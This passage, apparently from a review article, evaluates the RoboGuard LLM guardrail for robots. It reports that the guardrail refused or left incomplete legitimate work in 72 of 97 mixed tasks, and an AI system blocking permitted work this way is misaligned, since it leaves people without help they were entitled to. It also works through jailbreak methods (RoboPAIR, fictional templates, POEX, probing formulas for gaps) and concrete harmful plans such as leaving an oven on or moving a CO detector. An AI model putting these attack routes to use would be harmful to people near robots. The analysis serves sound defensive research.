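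*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on this task. Both received an instruction and a list of the propositions they could use. This tests whether a model can structure the formula correctly and match the instruction's wording to listed propositions, which is an easy kind of matching. An answer counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes, for comparison, a small model that the researchers trained for this task.

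| Test set | Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open APs: errands among numbered places and objects | 678 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Unseen Patterns: deeply nested formulas about colors | 1,992 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 |
| Mine Rover: commands for an inspection robot | 599 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 83.6 |

The two large models ran only once each, so the small differences between them mean little. The Mine Rover set most closely resembles a guardrail's work. It has a fixed list of 36 propositions and includes rules such as "hold still whenever a person is near". Each command contains one to three requirements. If errors are independent, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate of 2.8 percent per command is between 1 and 3 percent per requirement, close to the invented figure.

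All of these scores also count formulas that are merely too strict as errors, so the share of unsafe translations is probably lower.

### Matching phrases to names

VLTL-Bench, a benchmark English and colleagues published in July 2025, scores structure and matching separately. They filled 43 sentence templates with actions and objects from a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. Each sentence comes with its correct formula, a dictionary that links phrases to propositions, one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The warehouse sentences are deliberately indirect. For example, "Drop off the long chair to the loading dock" means `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`, and "the glass for alcoholic beverage" is a `wine_glass`.

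With the propositions already marked, a trained T5-base model wrote the correct structure for every sentence in all three settings. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted with nl2spec, did so for 88 to 92 percent of them. Models were much less accurate at matching. The best model in each setting found every proposition in 68.6 percent of sentences for search and rescue (GPT-4o-mini), 51.4 percent for traffic lights (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 13.0 percent for the warehouse (GPT-4.1-mini).

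These models are old and mostly small, and the test is harder than RoboGuard's task in one respect. The prompt behind the two higher scores didn't list the available names, so the models had to infer them from nine examples. A second prompt listed the names but gave only three examples, and the results were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy per proposition rose from 23.8 to 34.4 percent in the warehouse and fell from 67.4 to 27.9 percent for traffic lights. RoboGuard's translator is given the names, and its rules don't describe a bench as a long chair, so it should make far fewer matching errors. The constraint on the apparently nonexistent `construction_1` suggests that it does make some.

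If a formula contains a wrong name and the action it names never occurs, a prohibition on that action accepts every plan, while a demand for it rejects every plan. VLTL-Bench's results fit this pattern. In the warehouse, with T5-base writing the structure and a GPT model doing the matching, 71.4 percent of the formulas accepted the good sequence and 74.8 percent rejected the bad one, but only 46.2 percent did both. These figures imply that every failing formula either accepted both sequences or rejected both. About a quarter of all the formulas accepted the violation.

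English and colleagues report the same 46.2 percent as the accuracy of the whole translation in the warehouse. That figure is probably too high, because a formula can handle two sample sequences correctly and still be wrong about others, and no model matched all the propositions in more than 13 percent of the sentences.

### Why valid syntax doesn't guarantee the right meaning

A language model writes a formula one token at a time, a token being a symbol, a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵥ, and software converts the scores into probabilities. *Constrained decoding* adds a parser, which reads the unfinished formula and works out the set *V*ₜ of tokens that the grammar allows next. The software sets all other scores to minus infinity, which gives

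p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(zᵤ), summed over all u in Vₜ, if v is in Vₜ

p(v) = 0 otherwise

GraFT uses this method with T5, which reduces the choice at each step from 32,182 tokens to at most 20. After `G(`, for example, the model can write `!` or the start of a proposition, but not `&`. Every formula the model finishes is therefore syntactically valid, although a limit on output length can still cut one off.

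However, `G(goto(lab))` and `G(!goto(lab))` are both valid. The grammar contains nothing about people or laboratories, so it doesn't distinguish the formula that keeps the robot away from them. Schön and colleagues' own translator avoids free text by assembling a formula from answers to multiple-choice questions. It can't produce an invalid formula, but it still got 4.6 percent of the Mine Rover commands wrong.

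A language model can produce valid formulas much more often than correct ones. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tests a translation tool, also called LTLGuard, on 70 requirements. The tool is designed for models small enough to run on local machines. With the grammar written into its prompt, the model Qwen2.5-14B produced valid formulas 57.1 percent of the time and correct ones 34.2 percent of the time. Constrained decoding raised these figures to 97.1 and 50.0 percent. The share of formulas that were valid but wrong therefore doubled, from about 23 to 47 percent.

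This side effect matters for a guardrail because software that can't parse a formula can stop the robot and report an error, but it will enforce a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Constrained decoding fixed some translations, but it also turned many obvious failures into errors the software can't detect. Qwen2.5-14B did better, at 68.5 percent correct, with neither the grammar in its prompt nor any constraint on its output. Its best score, 78.6 percent, came when LTLGuard added worked examples similar to the sentence being translated and fed parser errors back to the model.

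### Consistent and still wrong

Andresel and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-14B's translations stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. For the renaming test, they wrote six sentences of the same form, including "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every message is eventually delivered". All six should produce `G(p -> F(q))` with different propositions. Without LTLGuard's additions, the model got three right. For the others, it wrote formulas such as `G(F(delivered))`, which requires deliveries to keep happening whether or not anyone has sent a message. The best configuration of LTLGuard got all six right.

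Andresel and colleagues tested rephrasing with two groups of three sentences. The unaided model translated both "Every message is eventually delivered" and "Every message will sooner or later be delivered" as `G(F(delivered))`, which is wrong. The researchers count identical wrong answers as robust because they treat robustness and correctness as separate properties. The best configuration translated these two sentences correctly but turned "No message is left undelivered" into `G(delivered)`, which requires a delivery at every step.

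The tests used only a few sentences and one model, so they show that these errors occur but can't show how often. They do give designers reason to doubt a formula even when several wordings of the rule lead to it.

In another small test, LTLGuard made errors on negative sentences, which make up most safety rules. It translated "requests are not granted" correctly as `G(!granted)`, but it translated "No request shall be granted" as `G(!request)`, which forbids making requests instead of granting them. With two other wordings, it translated each requirement correctly but joined the results with "or" instead of "and", so a system could satisfy the combined formula by obeying only one requirement. RoboGuard avoids this last mistake between constraints because it always joins the translator's list with "and".

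Renaming objects needs some care in a robot guardrail, because only the structure should stay the same. If the map labels an object `drill_1` instead of `object_1`, the translator *should* write a different set of constraints, since the name is often its only evidence that the object is dangerous.

### Sentences with two correct translations

Some sentences have no single right formula. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The condition about A may apply only to the trip to C, or to both trips. Without the time limit, and with `|` for "or", the two readings in LTL are:

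- Narrow: `F(goto(B)) | (F(goto(C)) & G(!goto(A)))`
- Wide: `(F(goto(B)) | F(goto(C))) & G(!goto(A))`

The plan `goto(A)`, `goto(B)` satisfies the narrow formula because the robot reaches B and the condition about A doesn't apply. Its first step violates the wide formula. The difference is serious if a child is playing at A.

In this case the wide formula is the safe choice when it's unclear which reading the speaker meant, because every plan that satisfies it also satisfies the narrow formula. If a translator returns only one formula, the user can't tell from the output that the rule had two readings.

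Ambiguity also distorts the published error rates. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, audited four widely used datasets and found sentences such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there". It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1, yet the dataset accepts only one answer. They prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 with a few examples. On one synthetic dataset, the models' average accuracy was 76.5 percent with such sentences included and 97.4 percent without them. So most of the apparent mistakes were on sentences that people could reasonably read in two ways.

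The audit also found flaws that make models look better than they are. In one dataset, 76 percent of the test items were exact copies of training items. LTLGuard's results show how much such overlap can raise scores. On 36 difficult sentences, Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.0 percent when LTLGuard could retrieve examples with the same structure as the test sentences, and 50.0 percent when it couldn't. The second score rose to 63.9 percent when the researchers also accepted plausible alternative readings.

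The examples in a prompt can determine how the model interprets a sentence. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to a retrieved example, the model's translation of a similar sentence changed to match. RoboGuard's designers use this influence deliberately by giving the translator a fixed pattern for rules about obstruction. The pattern makes the output more predictable, but any flaw in it will probably reappear wherever the translator uses it.

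### Deciding what a vague rule covers

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *ambiguous* requirements, which have two or more plausible readings, from *vague* ones, which leave out details that a formula needs. "Do not harm anyone" is mainly vague. It doesn't mention knives, doorways or how close a robot may come to a person, so choosing between readings of the sentence won't produce a formula.

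ClarifySTL asks the user for the missing details before it translates. Its formulas are in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical signals and time limits. In the paper's main example, the user wants signal x₂ to decrease for 30 seconds if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2. The tool asks by how much, and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers 0.5, and the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The printed result is

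`F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) -> G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)`

In this logic, the second interval starts at the beginning of the run, not when x₁ passes 0.2. The formula also requires x₂ to be *below* 0.5 rather than to fall *by* 0.5. The translation was wrong even though the user supplied everything the tool prompted for.

RoboGuard's translator cannot ask for clarification, so it fills in the details from its general knowledge. The closest evidence on this step comes from a study of traffic law by Saha and colleagues, who used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at two temperatures, to formalize 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. The sections average 273 words, compared with 9 in a standard dataset of robot instructions. All four combinations of model and temperature gave equivalent formulas for 86.7 percent of the robot instructions but only 25.0 percent of the laws.

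Saha and colleagues then checked the translations by having the models compare their formulas with one another and revise them. For each final formula, they took the shortest sequence of events that violated it and had people judge whether that sequence also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws (84 percent). A failure means that the formula forbids something the law allows. A formula that omits half of the law's prohibitions can easily pass, so the 84 percent does not measure how often the formulas were safe to enforce.

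The main obstacle in that study was a lack of suitable propositions. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists specific behavior, such as speeding and following too closely, but the final formula was just `G(!ego_aggressive_driving)`. Some other component must then decide what counts as aggressive. RoboGuard's translator can't leave that kind of decision to another component, because its propositions are the robot's own commands and it has to list the dangerous ones itself.

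To measure how well a model grounds rules in a scene, researchers would need many scenes and, for each one, a list of the actions that experts think a rule should forbid. RoboGuard's attack tests involve grounding, but they count the harmful plans that get through. If the model omits a constraint, the tests detect the error only when an attack requires an action that the constraint would have forbidden.

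## Can someone who only instructs the robot exploit the translation?

A user of RoboGuard can't instruct the translator directly, because the user's words go only to the planner. The user can still look for a harmful plan that the formula happens to permit. A user may also be able to affect later formulas indirectly, because the translator works from a map that the robot extends while following the user's instructions. The developers' experiments measure how often the search for a permitted plan succeeds, but they provide little evidence about whether users can influence formulas through the map.

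### Where the user's words go

Ravichandran and colleagues claim that the translator is "robust to adversarial prompts" because the design keeps those prompts apart from the safety rules. To see how much this covers, we can write one round of the robot's work as two functions. Let *R* be the safety rules, *D* the description of the robot, *M*ₜ the map in round *t*, *u* the user's instruction and *h*ₜ the record of earlier actions and feedback. Then

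φₜ = Translator(R, D, Mₜ)

pₜ = Planner(u, Mₜ, hₜ)

The instruction *u* appears only in the second line, so a jailbreak can change this round's plan but not the formula the plan must satisfy.

The next map depends on what the robot did in this round:

Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, approved actions, sensor data)

The instruction can affect the *next* formula through the approved actions, which come from the planner. The table shows how each piece of information moves through the system.

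| Information | Goes to | Can the user affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, and replies to the planner's questions | Planner | Yes, directly |
| Safety rules and robot description | Translator | No, the designer fixes them before the robot starts |
| Plan | Checker | Yes, through the planner |
| Sensor data and results of actions | World model | Indirectly, by sending the robot somewhere or having it look for something |
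| World model | Planner and translator | Only through what the robot explores |
| Formula | Checker | Only through the world model |

Isolation also keeps useful information out. If a user warns the robot about a gas leak in the store, the warning reaches the planner but not the translator, so the formula will keep permitting trips to the store until some sign of the leak appears on the map. A planner that works properly would probably stay away anyway, but the guardrail is there in case the planner fails.

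### How an instruction can change the map

*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the planner and mapping software that the RoboGuard team built on. The planner works out the intermediate steps of a vague request. In one example, a user needs to cross a river. The planner infers that a boat would help and that boats are often near docks, so it sets the mapping software to look for boats and sends the robot to map the dock. The user's request thus determines both where the robot goes and what it looks for.

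Suppose a user can see someone in a lab that the robot hasn't mapped yet. The translator has no evidence of a person there, so `map_region(lab)` passes the check and the robot drives in. RoboGuard allowed exploration for the same reason in the collision test on the real Jackal, although the next formula stopped the robot from approaching the person it had found. SPINE also tells its planner that the robot will execute only the first action of each plan before the planner receives updates and can replan. But one action may be enough if the robot's arrival is itself harmful, as it was in the bomb example.

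A manipulated planner might also keep people off the map. SPINE's `set_labels` function takes a list of object names and configures the detector to look for them. If the planner listed only chairs, the detector might never report a person, and nothing on the map would prompt the translator to write constraints about people. RoboGuard's published list of functions omits `set_labels`, so its developers may have prevented this by fixing the labels themselves. But the list also omits `explore_region`, which the planner called in the bomb example, so it may be incomplete.

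If the translator's prompt really did leave out `explore_region`, the translator would be unlikely to forbid that command, even though in SPINE it drives the robot to a region before exploring the surroundings. The function also tries to add four new regions around the one it visits, at a distance that the planner chooses. A ban on the original region doesn't cover the new ones. If one of them lies beside a person, the next translation has to add a ban, and the translator may have little more than coordinates to work from.

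The last route is the question that the planner writes when it calls `inspect`. SPINE can store the image-reading model's answer on the map as a note, such as "this car is damaged", so a user who influences the question could influence the note. This probably doesn't matter in RoboGuard as published, because the map format in the translator's prompt gives each node only a name and coordinates. It would matter in a version that included these notes in the map it passed to the translator.

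The probability bound for the whole system therefore needs a qualification. It has no separate term for the planner, but a manipulated planner could raise one of its terms, the chance that the world model is wrong.

### Finding a gap without touching the translator

Let *H* be the set of plans that would achieve an attacker's aim and that the designer's rule forbids. To exploit a gap in the existing formula, φ, the attacker has to get the planner to propose a plan that is in both *H* and *L*(φ), the set of plans that φ admits. To *manipulate the translator*, the attacker has to make it write a different formula, φ′, that admits a plan from *H* that φ would have excluded.

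The difference between exploiting a gap in the formula and manipulating the translation matters because a sufficient formula leaves no gap to exploit, but manipulation can make a sufficient formula insufficient. A user who steers the robot's exploration changes the translator's input only by affecting which parts of the building appear on the map. The user can't add their own sentences to that input, although someone who places written text in the robot's surroundings might be able to.

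Exploiting a gap in the formula may not even require a jailbreak. In the road-sign example, the formula left the robot free to `inspect` the bench near the pedestrian, and a request to check a bench gives the planner no reason to refuse. The planner is trained to refuse harmful requests and the formula restricts only the actions it lists, so a harmless request for an unlisted action gets past both.

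The translator cannot close some gaps. Penn Engineering reports that when RoboPAIR's inventors asked jailbroken robots to locate weapons, the robots described how ordinary desks and chairs could be used to bludgeon people. SPINE gives such descriptions through `answer`, and RoboGuard's propositions don't distinguish one answer from another. If a drill is already on the map, the planner can tell the user where it is without moving the robot, and a formula could prevent this only by forbidding the robot to answer at all.

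### How many attacks get through

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviors: detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a restricted area, watching someone covertly and driving into a person. They wrote ten phrasings of each behavior and ran all 70 prompts in three environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for a total of 210 runs per attack. Outdoors, a road replaced the exit and a road sign replaced the shelf.

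The environments were maps based on a university laboratory, a whole floor of an office building and an office park, which together cover nearly 20,000 square meters. The researchers varied the maps by randomly adding and removing regions and objects. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

| Attack | What the attacker sees of the guardrail | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
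|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Superhero-film template | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | Nothing | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, black-box | Whether each plan passed | Not reported | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, gray-box with map | Whether each plan passed, and the map | Not reported | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, gray-box with guardrail | Whether each plan passed, the rules, the formulas, the translator's reasons and a verdict on each action | Not reported | 3.8% |
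| RoboPAIR, white-box | All of the above | Not reported | 5.2% |

For the third row, the researchers ran RoboPAIR against the planner alone, then tried the resulting prompts on the guarded robot. Those plans weren't chosen to evade a formula, so the 2.3 percent measures how often a harmful plan happened to satisfy every constraint. If the same prompts produced both figures, roughly one in 40 of the attacks that worked on the unguarded planner also worked with RoboGuard in place.

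The figures represent small numbers of events, since 2.3 percent of 210 runs is about five successes. A single success would be about 0.5 percent, so the 0.1 percent in the first row must come from a different count. The results also come from the developers themselves.

The planner's success rate on ten safe tasks, such as finding a seat, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed, stayed at 100 percent with RoboGuard. This is weak evidence that the formulas aren't too strict, because none of the tasks involved approaching a person or inspecting a tool, the two actions that the translator's constraints most often forbid.

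### What the attacker gains by seeing more

In the four adaptive attacks, RoboPAIR ran directly against the guarded robot and revised its prompts according to what it learned. The attacking model received a short account of how the guardrail works, and advice that a new fictional story wouldn't help. It had to steer the planner toward parts of the map that the guardrail had not flagged. Even the white-box attacker could read only the translator's formulas and the map, and could send text only to the planner. It did not have a model's internal parameters, which the term "white-box" often implies. The rise from 2.5 to 5.2 percent therefore measures what an attacker gains from knowing the formula, and none of the figures measures how easily text in the translator's own input could mislead the translator.

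The black-box attacker did little better than the prompts prepared in advance, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict is poor feedback. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) explains that PAIR, the chatbot attack that RoboPAIR extends, uses a judge model to score each response from one to ten, which shows whether the attack is getting closer to success. The rejection of a plan doesn't show this. An attacker who receives the formula and a verdict on each action knows exactly which step failed.

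Ravichandran and colleagues describe the increase as marginal and conclude that RoboGuard "may still be susceptible to a strong adaptive attacker". Chance could explain the whole trend. If the runs were independent, 11 successes in 210, the white-box result, would be compatible with true rates from about 3 to 9 percent, and 5 successes with rates from about 1 to 5.5 percent. The order of the results is what one would expect if knowledge helps, though, and there are reasons to think that a determined attacker could do better than 5.2 percent:

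- RoboPAIR ran for only five rounds.
- GPT-4o served as attacker, judge, planner and translator. If the translator overlooked a danger, the attacker was probably prone to overlook it too.
- Someone who has the formula and the map doesn't need a language model to search for gaps. An ordinary program could list every command that takes the robot to a given person and check which of them the formula leaves open.

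The average also doesn't show how the risk differs between scenes. No number of attempts will work in a scene with a sufficient formula, but an attacker who finds a gap in another scene's formula can use it again until the map changes. The average therefore doesn't predict how many attempts an attacker needs in a given scene. An attacker would need about 13 attempts for an even chance of success only if every attack had an independent 5.2 percent chance.

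Cost is a weaker obstacle to attackers than it may seem. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists expense and the need for significant access to the target model as limitations of RoboPAIR and similar methods. Ravichandran and colleagues also cite as an advantage of RoboGuard that an adaptive attack took 15 model queries and between about 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, while one RoboGuard check took a single query and about 4,300 tokens. But 15 queries is not many, and the defender has to run a check every time the robot plans, while the attacker can stop once an attack works. The superhero template needed no search and succeeded in 82.3 percent of runs on the unguarded planner. According to Penn Engineering, RoboPAIR jailbroke the Unitree Go2 with access only to prompts and responses.

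### What happens when the translator doesn't reason first

The translator normally writes a short reason for each constraint. To find out how much this helps, Ravichandran and colleagues removed the reasoning step and had the model write the formula directly. They also raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, with and without reasoning. They used RoboPAIR on the office-building maps.

| Translator | Attack success rate | Successes if each rate comes from 70 attempts |
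|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 4.3% | 3 |
| With reasoning, higher temperature | 4.3% | 3 |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% | 9 |
| Without reasoning, higher temperature | 25.7% | 18 |

The attacker had no more access in the last row than in the first, and the checking software was the same, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the extra successes to worse formulas. This is the best evidence in the paper that the system's safety depends on the quality of the translation. The difference between 3 and 9 successes could be partly luck, but the difference between 3 and 18 is much too large for that. The reasoning step added only about 330 tokens to each check.

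The paper illustrates the effect with a scene containing a person, a drill and a doorway. With reasoning, the translator prohibited going to the person and inspecting the drill, and used the usual pattern to keep the doorway clear. Without reasoning, it kept the constraint on the drill, omitted the one on the person, and banned the doorway outright. Only the omission could have raised the attack success rate, because it makes the robot less safe, whereas the ban makes it less useful.

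Even the better formula may be flawed. It prohibits `goto(person_1)`, but in the published function list `goto` takes a region, and a person is an object. The illustration may be simplified, but taken literally, the constraint forbids a command that the planner can't validly give and still allows the robot to go to the region where the person is standing.

### The trial on a real robot

For the physical trial, the researchers put SPINE and RoboGuard on the Jackal and used 35 prompts, five phrasings of each harmful behavior. The planner refused all 35 as direct requests. With RoboPAIR, all 35 succeeded on the unguarded robot and none did with RoboGuard on. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard on.

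Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result to their buildings having easier scenes than the ones they could create in simulation. That may be right, but chance alone could also account for it. If the true success rate were 2.3 percent, as in the simulations, 35 independent attempts would produce no successes about 44 percent of the time. No successes in 35 attempts is also compatible with a true rate as high as 8 percent. The trial also didn't test what an attacker could do on a real robot after seeing the formula, because the researchers had prepared all of its RoboPAIR prompts without access to the guardrail.

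## What have independent tests of the guardrail found?

RoboGuard's developers reported that 2.3 to 5.2 percent of RoboPAIR attacks succeeded against their guardrail in simulation, depending on how much the attacker could see. Three outside groups tested it in 2026. In tests with the original robot and attacks, 6 to 10 percent of attacks succeeded, but the samples were too small to show a real difference from the developers' figures. Results on other robots and tasks were mostly much worse, and RoboGuard failed to block any attacks of one type.

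### The original attacks, run again

Taheri and colleagues used RoboPAIR to turn the 70 harmful prompts from the RoboGuard paper into jailbreaks. They kept RoboGuard's robot functions, built the map with the Jackal's mapping software and used GPT-4o at temperature zero throughout. The attacks produced a harmful plan in 69 of 70 cases without a guardrail and in 4 with RoboGuard. Of the other 66 attacks in the RoboGuard test, the system refused 58 outright, and in the remaining 8 the planner produced something useless but harmless.

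They then varied the test in three ways. In one, RoboPAIR attacked the guarded robot directly, with access to much the same information as in the developers' white-box test. In another, they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model. In the third, they used Compound, a set of 97 longer instructions that Taheri and colleagues wrote. Most of these mix ordinary chores with one harmful step. The robot has nine actions, including `grab`, `open`, `switchon` and `puton`.

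The last column below gives the range of true rates that fits each result at 95 percent confidence, if the attempts are independent.

| Test | Successful attacks | Rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, prompts prepared in advance | about 5 of 210 | 2.3% | 1–5.5% |
| Developers, white-box | 11 of 210 | 5.2% | 3–9% |
| Rerun, prompts prepared in advance | 4 of 70 | 5.7% | 2–14% |
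| Rerun, formulas visible | 7 of 70 | 10.0% | 4–20% |
| Rerun, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 7 of 70 | 10.0% | 4–20% |
| Compound | 9 of 97 | 9.3% | 4–17% |

The ranges overlap so much that chance could easily account for the differences between the two studies. The ranges are probably also too narrow, because the four successes could all come from one gap in one formula. Taheri and colleagues describe a single map for the 70 prompts, and at temperature zero an isolated translator should produce nearly the same formula from it each time.

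The Gemini result doesn't show how much the choice of translator matters, because the planner changed too. Both models are less capable than the two current ones that Schön and colleagues tested on translation, so these figures may understate what RoboGuard could do with a better translator.

The Compound figure also makes RoboGuard look better than it was, because even a robot that refused everything would have had an attack success rate of zero. RoboGuard accepts or rejects a whole plan, and a long plan has more steps that could break an overly strict constraint. It handled only 16 of the 97 instructions correctly, by either refusing a pure attack or completing just the legitimate part of a mixed request. In another 72 cases, the robot did no harm but refused legitimate work or left it incomplete.

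Taheri and colleagues also tested a system without formulas, in which GPT-4o writes a plan and then judges and revises it in plain language. It let through 3 of the 70 prepared attacks, 4 of the 70 adaptive ones and 14 of the 97 Compound attacks. RoboGuard let through 4, 7 and 9. These samples give no clear sign that translating the rules into logic made the robot safer than having the same model judge and revise the plan in plain language.

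Taheri and colleagues used a language model to label the outcomes, and people then checked the labels. They were also presenting a rival system, RuleGraph, so they had an interest in showing where RoboGuard fails. Their basic result is close to the developers' own, so bias is not an obvious worry there. Bias is a greater concern for Compound and for the two failures they chose to describe in detail.

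### The oven that must stay on

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an incorrect formula. This finding is less informative than it seems, because their tests used an accurate map and no physical robot, so little else could fail. The two examples are more useful because they show how the formulas were wrong.

In the first, the user asks the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven running with its door open. The translator wrote `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbids turning the oven *off*. Leaving out the walking, a plan such as

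`switchon(oven)`, `open(oven)`, `grab(oven_mitt)`, `puton(oven_mitt, counter)`

passes, because it never switches the oven off. If the planner had added `close(oven)` and `switchoff(oven)` at the end, RoboGuard would have rejected the plan. The formula thus admits the fire hazard and blocks the remedy.

Forbidding `switchon(oven)` instead would have stopped this attack, but it would also have stopped the robot from ever cooking. A more useful pair of constraints would be

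`G(switchon(oven) -> F(switchoff(oven))) & G(open(oven) -> F(close(oven)))`

which lets the robot use the oven as long as the same plan later turns it off and shuts the door.

Nobody could spot the error from the syntax alone, because `G(!switchoff(x))` is a sensible constraint for a smoke alarm but a dangerous one for an oven. A missing safety rule probably wasn't the cause, since the translator evidently treated the oven's switch as relevant.

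### The detector on the closet shelf

In the second example, a prompt that reads like a routine audit has the robot take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf, where it no longer works. The translator wrote a rule against switching the detector off but none against picking it up, so the guardrail allowed the plan.

The translator also added a constraint that the detector, once grabbed, must end up on the closet shelf. Taheri and colleagues describe it in words, but in LTL it would look something like

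`G(grab(co_detector) -> F(puton(co_detector, closet_shelf)))`

A robot that leaves the detector alone satisfies this constraint. If the robot picks the detector up, its plan can pass only if it puts the detector where the attacker wanted it. RoboGuard would reject a plan to pick up the detector, dust behind it and put it straight back.

A translator that reads only the rules, the robot's functions and the map has no obvious reason to choose the attacker's destination. If it had also read the user's instruction, it could have mistaken part of the request for a requirement. That would also explain why the formula forbids turning off the oven, which the attacker wanted left on. But RoboGuard's design doesn't give the translator the user's instruction, so this would be a fault in the test, not in the guardrail.

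Taheri and colleagues don't report whether the translator in their version of RoboGuard saw the user's instruction, and their paper contains evidence for both possibilities. They describe RoboGuard as a single model call that turns safety rules into LTL for the current scene, with no mention of the user's request. They also say the adaptive attack succeeds because the attacker can steer toward hazards the formula misses, which is how an attack on an isolated translator would work. But they partly blame long, complicated instructions for the incomplete formulas, and an instruction's length can't affect a translator that doesn't receive it. The Compound scenes may have been harder for other reasons, though, such as the larger set of actions.

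This could also be a coincidence. The map may have had few places other than the shelf where a detector could go, and RoboGuard's standing instructions give the translator a "whenever this, eventually that" pattern to copy. Taheri and colleagues also presumably picked striking cases. Still, two examples in which the formula protects the attacker's goal make a leak a serious possibility. Anyone with their code could test for one by changing the destination in the user's instruction from the shelf to a drawer, keeping the map the same, and checking whether the formula changes.

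If there was a leak, it probably affected all of their RoboGuard runs, and the figures are for a weaker system than the one its developers built.

### Household tasks in a simulator

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails, none of them their own. They used 300 harmful instructions from an existing benchmark, SafeAgentBench, involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. A robot with 17 actions carried them out in AI2-THOR, which simulates household interiors.

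Each instruction went through five attacks. Three were templates from an earlier study, BadRobot. One sets the request in a fictional context, one tells the planner to list the steps even if it refuses, and one rewords the request to sound harmless. The fourth attack, POEX, adds a short string of text that an optimization program has found to weaken refusals. The fifth was RoboPAIR.

Wang and colleagues measured two things. The *bypass rate* is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The *hazard success rate* is the share in which the harmful outcome actually occurs in the simulator. These are the results, in percent, with GPT-4o as the planner:

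| Attack | RoboGuard never intervenes | Harm with RoboGuard | Harm with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional context | 80.47 | 28.96 | 55.29 |
| Steps despite refusal | 78.31 | 22.37 | 48.12 |
| Harmless wording | 85.91 | 15.77 | 32.43 |
| POEX | 78.52 | 22.82 | 53.20 |
| RoboPAIR | 87.03 | 29.35 | 49.66 |
| Average | 82.05 | 23.85 | 47.74 |

With the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard made no interventions in 92.67 percent of episodes, and the harm rate fell from 41.91 to 23.70 percent. Each average covers about 1,500 episodes, so chance affects these results much less than those of the rerun.

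RoboGuard roughly halved the number of harmful outcomes, which is a better measure of its performance than the 82 percent. The 82 percent is not the share of dangerous plans that RoboGuard missed, because more than half of the attacks caused no harm even without a guardrail, and in many of those there may have been nothing to stop.

It isn't clear how RoboGuard did this. Wang and colleagues credit replanning, in which the planner tries again after a rejection, but the algorithm in the RoboGuard paper has no such step. They also define a bypass as an episode in which the guardrail never intervened, so no rejection can have triggered a new plan. The intervention rates are also too low to explain the drop in harm. RoboGuard intervened in 17.95 percent of the GPT-4o episodes, so preventing harm in all of them would have reduced harm by at most 17.95 points, but harm fell by 23.89 points. With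 DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboGuard intervened in 7.33 percent of episodes and harm fell by 18.21 points. The mismatch appears for every attack with both planners, but not in any other guardrail's averages.

One explanation is that the bypass rate includes episodes in which RoboGuard rejected a plan and then accepted its replacement, in which case 82 percent is too high. Another is that connecting RoboGuard changed the planner's behavior in a way unrelated to the formulas, for example by making it write plans in a format that the simulator executed less successfully. Part of the fall in harm would then have nothing to do with safety rules.

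RoboGuard rarely interfered with legitimate work. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it wrongly stopped 3.34 percent of 300 safe instructions. Its own processing took 7.59 seconds per episode with GPT-4o as the planner, a delay that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model call that writes the formulas.

### Bad translations, missing rules or a poor fit

All of these studies used the RoboPAIR attack, so their results can be roughly compared. In the developers' tests, attacks succeeded about 3 percent as often with RoboGuard as without it, compared with 6 percent in the rerun by Taheri and colleagues and 59 percent in the simulated households. Because the attack method was the same, most of the difference must come from the robot, the tasks, the rules or the way the researchers installed and scored the guardrail.

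A harmful plan can pass for reasons unrelated to translation. The designer's rules may not cover the harm, so even a perfect formula would allow it. Or researchers may lose information when they adapt RoboGuard to a new robot, because the map omits an object or the list of functions can't express what makes an action dangerous.

Wang and colleagues don't report which rules they gave RoboGuard, so their results can't separate these causes. If they used the three from the developers' main experiments (respect privacy, harm nobody, avoid hazardous areas), the rule against harm would cover a fire or a poisoning only if the translator inferred that someone might get hurt. None of the three covers damage to property, which Wang and colleagues also count as harmful. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the formulas forbade very little, but either missing rules or poor translation could explain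 that.

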